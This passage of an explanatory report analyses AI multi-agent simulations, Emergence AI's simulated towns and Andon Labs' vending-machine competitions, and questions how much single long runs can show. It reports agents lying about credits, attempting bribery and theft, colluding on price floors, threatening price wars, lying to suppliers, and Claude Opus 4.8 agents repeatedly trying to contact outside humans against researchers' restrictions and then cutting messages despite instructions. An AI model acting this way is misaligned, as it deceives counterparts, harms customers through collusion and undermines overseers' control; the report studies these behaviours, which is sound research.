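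The researchers confirmed 18 such lies in Claude's town, seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. Claude's total is the highest partly because its town lasted much longer than Grok's. Both towns had about one confirmed lie a day.

Agents also tried to buy votes and to pay others to harm a third agent, but these deals nearly always fell through. In Grok's town alone, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribe. The agents had no binding contracts. Sometimes the promised payment never arrived, and sometimes the other agent voted the opposite way or returned the money.

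### Claude's agents in the mixed town

Donmez (2026) reported for the Anadolu news agency in June that Claude's agents were peaceful among themselves but turned to theft and coercion in the mixed town. The claim comes from Emergence AI, which suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

The published counts offer only slight support for this. The two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three, two of which were thefts. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent. The company's summary gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, so the two totals must come from different runs or different ways of counting. The crime count did not include threats, and Akkil and colleagues write that they had not yet measured coercion systematically.

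Kade may have copied the thieves around it, as the company suggests. It may also have robbed an agent that had robbed it first, or stolen credits because it was about to run out of energy in a town where most agents died. The counts by agent don't distinguish between these explanations, because they leave out who the victims were and what happened just before each theft.

On the other measure, deception, Claude's agents behaved better in the mixed town than in their own. None of the 12 deceptions the researchers confirmed there came from a Claude agent. At the rate in Claude's own town, two agents would have told three or four lies about their credits.

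Grok's agents changed much more than Claude's. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a mostly law-abiding population. Grok agents may also have provoked each other into further attacks, which happened less when three of them lived among seven other agents. Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as either saturation or growing restraint. A simpler explanation may be that seven of the ten agents died at the point when crime levelled off, according to the company's summary.

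One of the seven was apparently Mira, a Gemini agent with 102 crimes, the second-highest total in the town. Removing an agent required 70 per cent of the vote, and Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

### Newer models in eight more towns

Emergence AI later ran eight towns with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. According to the business publication Inc. Russia, some agents that committed dozens or hundreds of harmful acts a day in single-model towns almost stopped in the mixed town. Living alongside badly behaved agents therefore does not always make an agent behave worse. Grok's agents committed the most violent or unlawful acts in this mixed town, whereas Gemini's agents committed most of the crime in the first one. The company ran each of these towns only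 once, and the researchers warn that they cannot tell from the results how often such effects occur.

In the Claude Opus 4.8 town, the agents cooperated with each other against the wishes of the researchers running the simulation. They decided together to contact humans outside it and kept trying through four rounds of restrictions. When the researchers finally blocked them, the agents took a vow of silence and sent each other about 81 per cent fewer messages, although they had been told to keep working. Agents that cooperate well with each other can thus be uncooperative towards everyone else, as sellers are when they agree on prices.

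### A price floor and who broke it

In July 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, placed Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in charge of three vending machines on a simulated tourist street in San Francisco. The models found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, and they could email each other. They knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which model they were dealing with. They could also complain to the management, which never acted on a complaint.

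Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the first price agreement. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a drink, when a bottle cost the sellers $1.50. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify Opus 5. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports that Sol proposed the minimum price and soon sold below it.

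A rough calculation shows why a one-cent cut was tempting. Suppose each of the three sellers sells N bottles a day at $2.15, the total number sold stays the same, and every customer goes to the cheapest machine. Keeping the agreement earns a seller $0.65 × N a day. Undercutting the others by a cent earns it $0.64 × 3N, or $1.92 × N, a day until they respond, which is $1.27 × N more than keeping the agreement would.

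If the others match the new price, each seller earns $0.64 × N from then on. The cheat earns one cent less per bottle than under the agreement, which would take 127 days to cancel the gain. Matching therefore protects a seller's share of the customers but hardly deters the next cut. If the others dropped their price to $1.50 instead, they would cancel the gain in two days but give up their own profits too.

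The instructions may have made such agreements even less stable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the others. A model could get ahead by breaking a price floor, but not by keeping to one that raised everyone's profits equally.

Over six games, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. A model that makes more agreements has more to break, so these totals don't show which model was least reliable. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) confirms that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. The totals also combine cases where a seller cheated first with cases where it abandoned an agreement after a rival had cheated, as Opus did when it matched Sol's price.

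Claude Opus 5 also invented a sanction that was not built into the game. It began to sell goods wholesale, offered its rivals discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

GPT-5.6 Sol won the competition. Some press reports say that Opus 5 won with an average of $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as Opus 5's average from games it played alone.

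### When defection helps the customer

An agent that breaks an agreement in the fishery takes fish from everyone else, whereas a seller that breaks a price agreement takes sales from its rivals but lets customers pay less. A model that kept all its promises to a cartel would therefore be cooperating with other sellers at the public's expense. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later made similar proposals.

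Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. This suggests that Opus 5 did not break its agreements for the customers' sake.

Andon Labs ran similar competitions before and after the one in July. The June results come from its post *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

| Competition | Model | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026, five games | Claude Fable 5 | Proposed them |
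| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted but never proposed them |
| | GPT-5.5 | Never accepted |
| July 2026, six games | Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined them in every game |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed the $2.15 floor |
| | Kimi K3 | Joined them |
| September 2026, four games | Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected them about thirty times |
| | GPT-6 Sol | Took no part |
| | Grok 4.7 | Took no part |

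Claude Opus 5 proposed price agreements and broke its promises, while Claude Opus 5.5 decided against agreements and made no promises. Neither model reliably kept prices high. Their rivals also differed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because each model made its own decision about agreements. Models that refused to join a cartel were not always honest in other dealings. All three of the September models lied to suppliers, for example by inventing cheaper offers from competitors.

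### The limits of single long runs

These simulations allow conduct that a ten-round game does not. A seller can promise a minimum price, break the promise the same day and then report the rival that retaliates. Agents in a town can turn against another resident over several days and refer back to old offences in their notes. This freedom also makes it hard to work out what caused an outcome.

A town is also closer to one observation than to thousands, because one early theft or fire can affect everything that follows. The Claude agents' 8,168 actions in the mixed town were therefore not separate tests. If the company repeated the town twenty times, Kade might steal in every run or in none. The vending competition provides more separate tests, with six games, but a model that joined price agreements in only 60 per cent of games would still join them in all six about 5 per cent of the time.

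Cost is one reason for the small numbers. Andon Labs says one simulated year with a single vending machine costs $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $476 for Claude Opus 5.5. The eight later towns required more than 850,000 calls to the models.

Researchers would need to do more than repeat the simulation to find out whether Claude's agents learned from the other agents to steal, because the mixed town differed from Claude's own town in the number of Claude agents, the number of deaths and the amount of crime. They could keep the two Claude agents and replace only the two Gemini agents that committed most of the crimes, much as experiments with controlled mixed groups change one agent at a time. They would also need to know how much an agent gained by stealing. Anyone can calculate what an agent in the fishery gives up by taking 5 tons instead of 10, but nobody can say how much an honest agent gave up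 in a town with more than 120 tools.

Inc. Russia reports that the models in the vending test also knew they were in a simulation. It says the researchers see the test as a source of individual observations and do not consider it sufficient for comparing how trustworthy the models are.

Some of these results match the controlled studies. Affonso's large Claude models usually cooperated with partners that cooperated, as the agents in Claude's first town mostly did. Both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke contracts with an honest partner when Sajja and colleagues told them to maximise their earnings. Gemini 3 Flash fits less well, because it cooperated more than the other cheaper models in Affonso's games but had the most violent town. Its near-total refusal to forgive might explain the difference, if it kept old feuds going.
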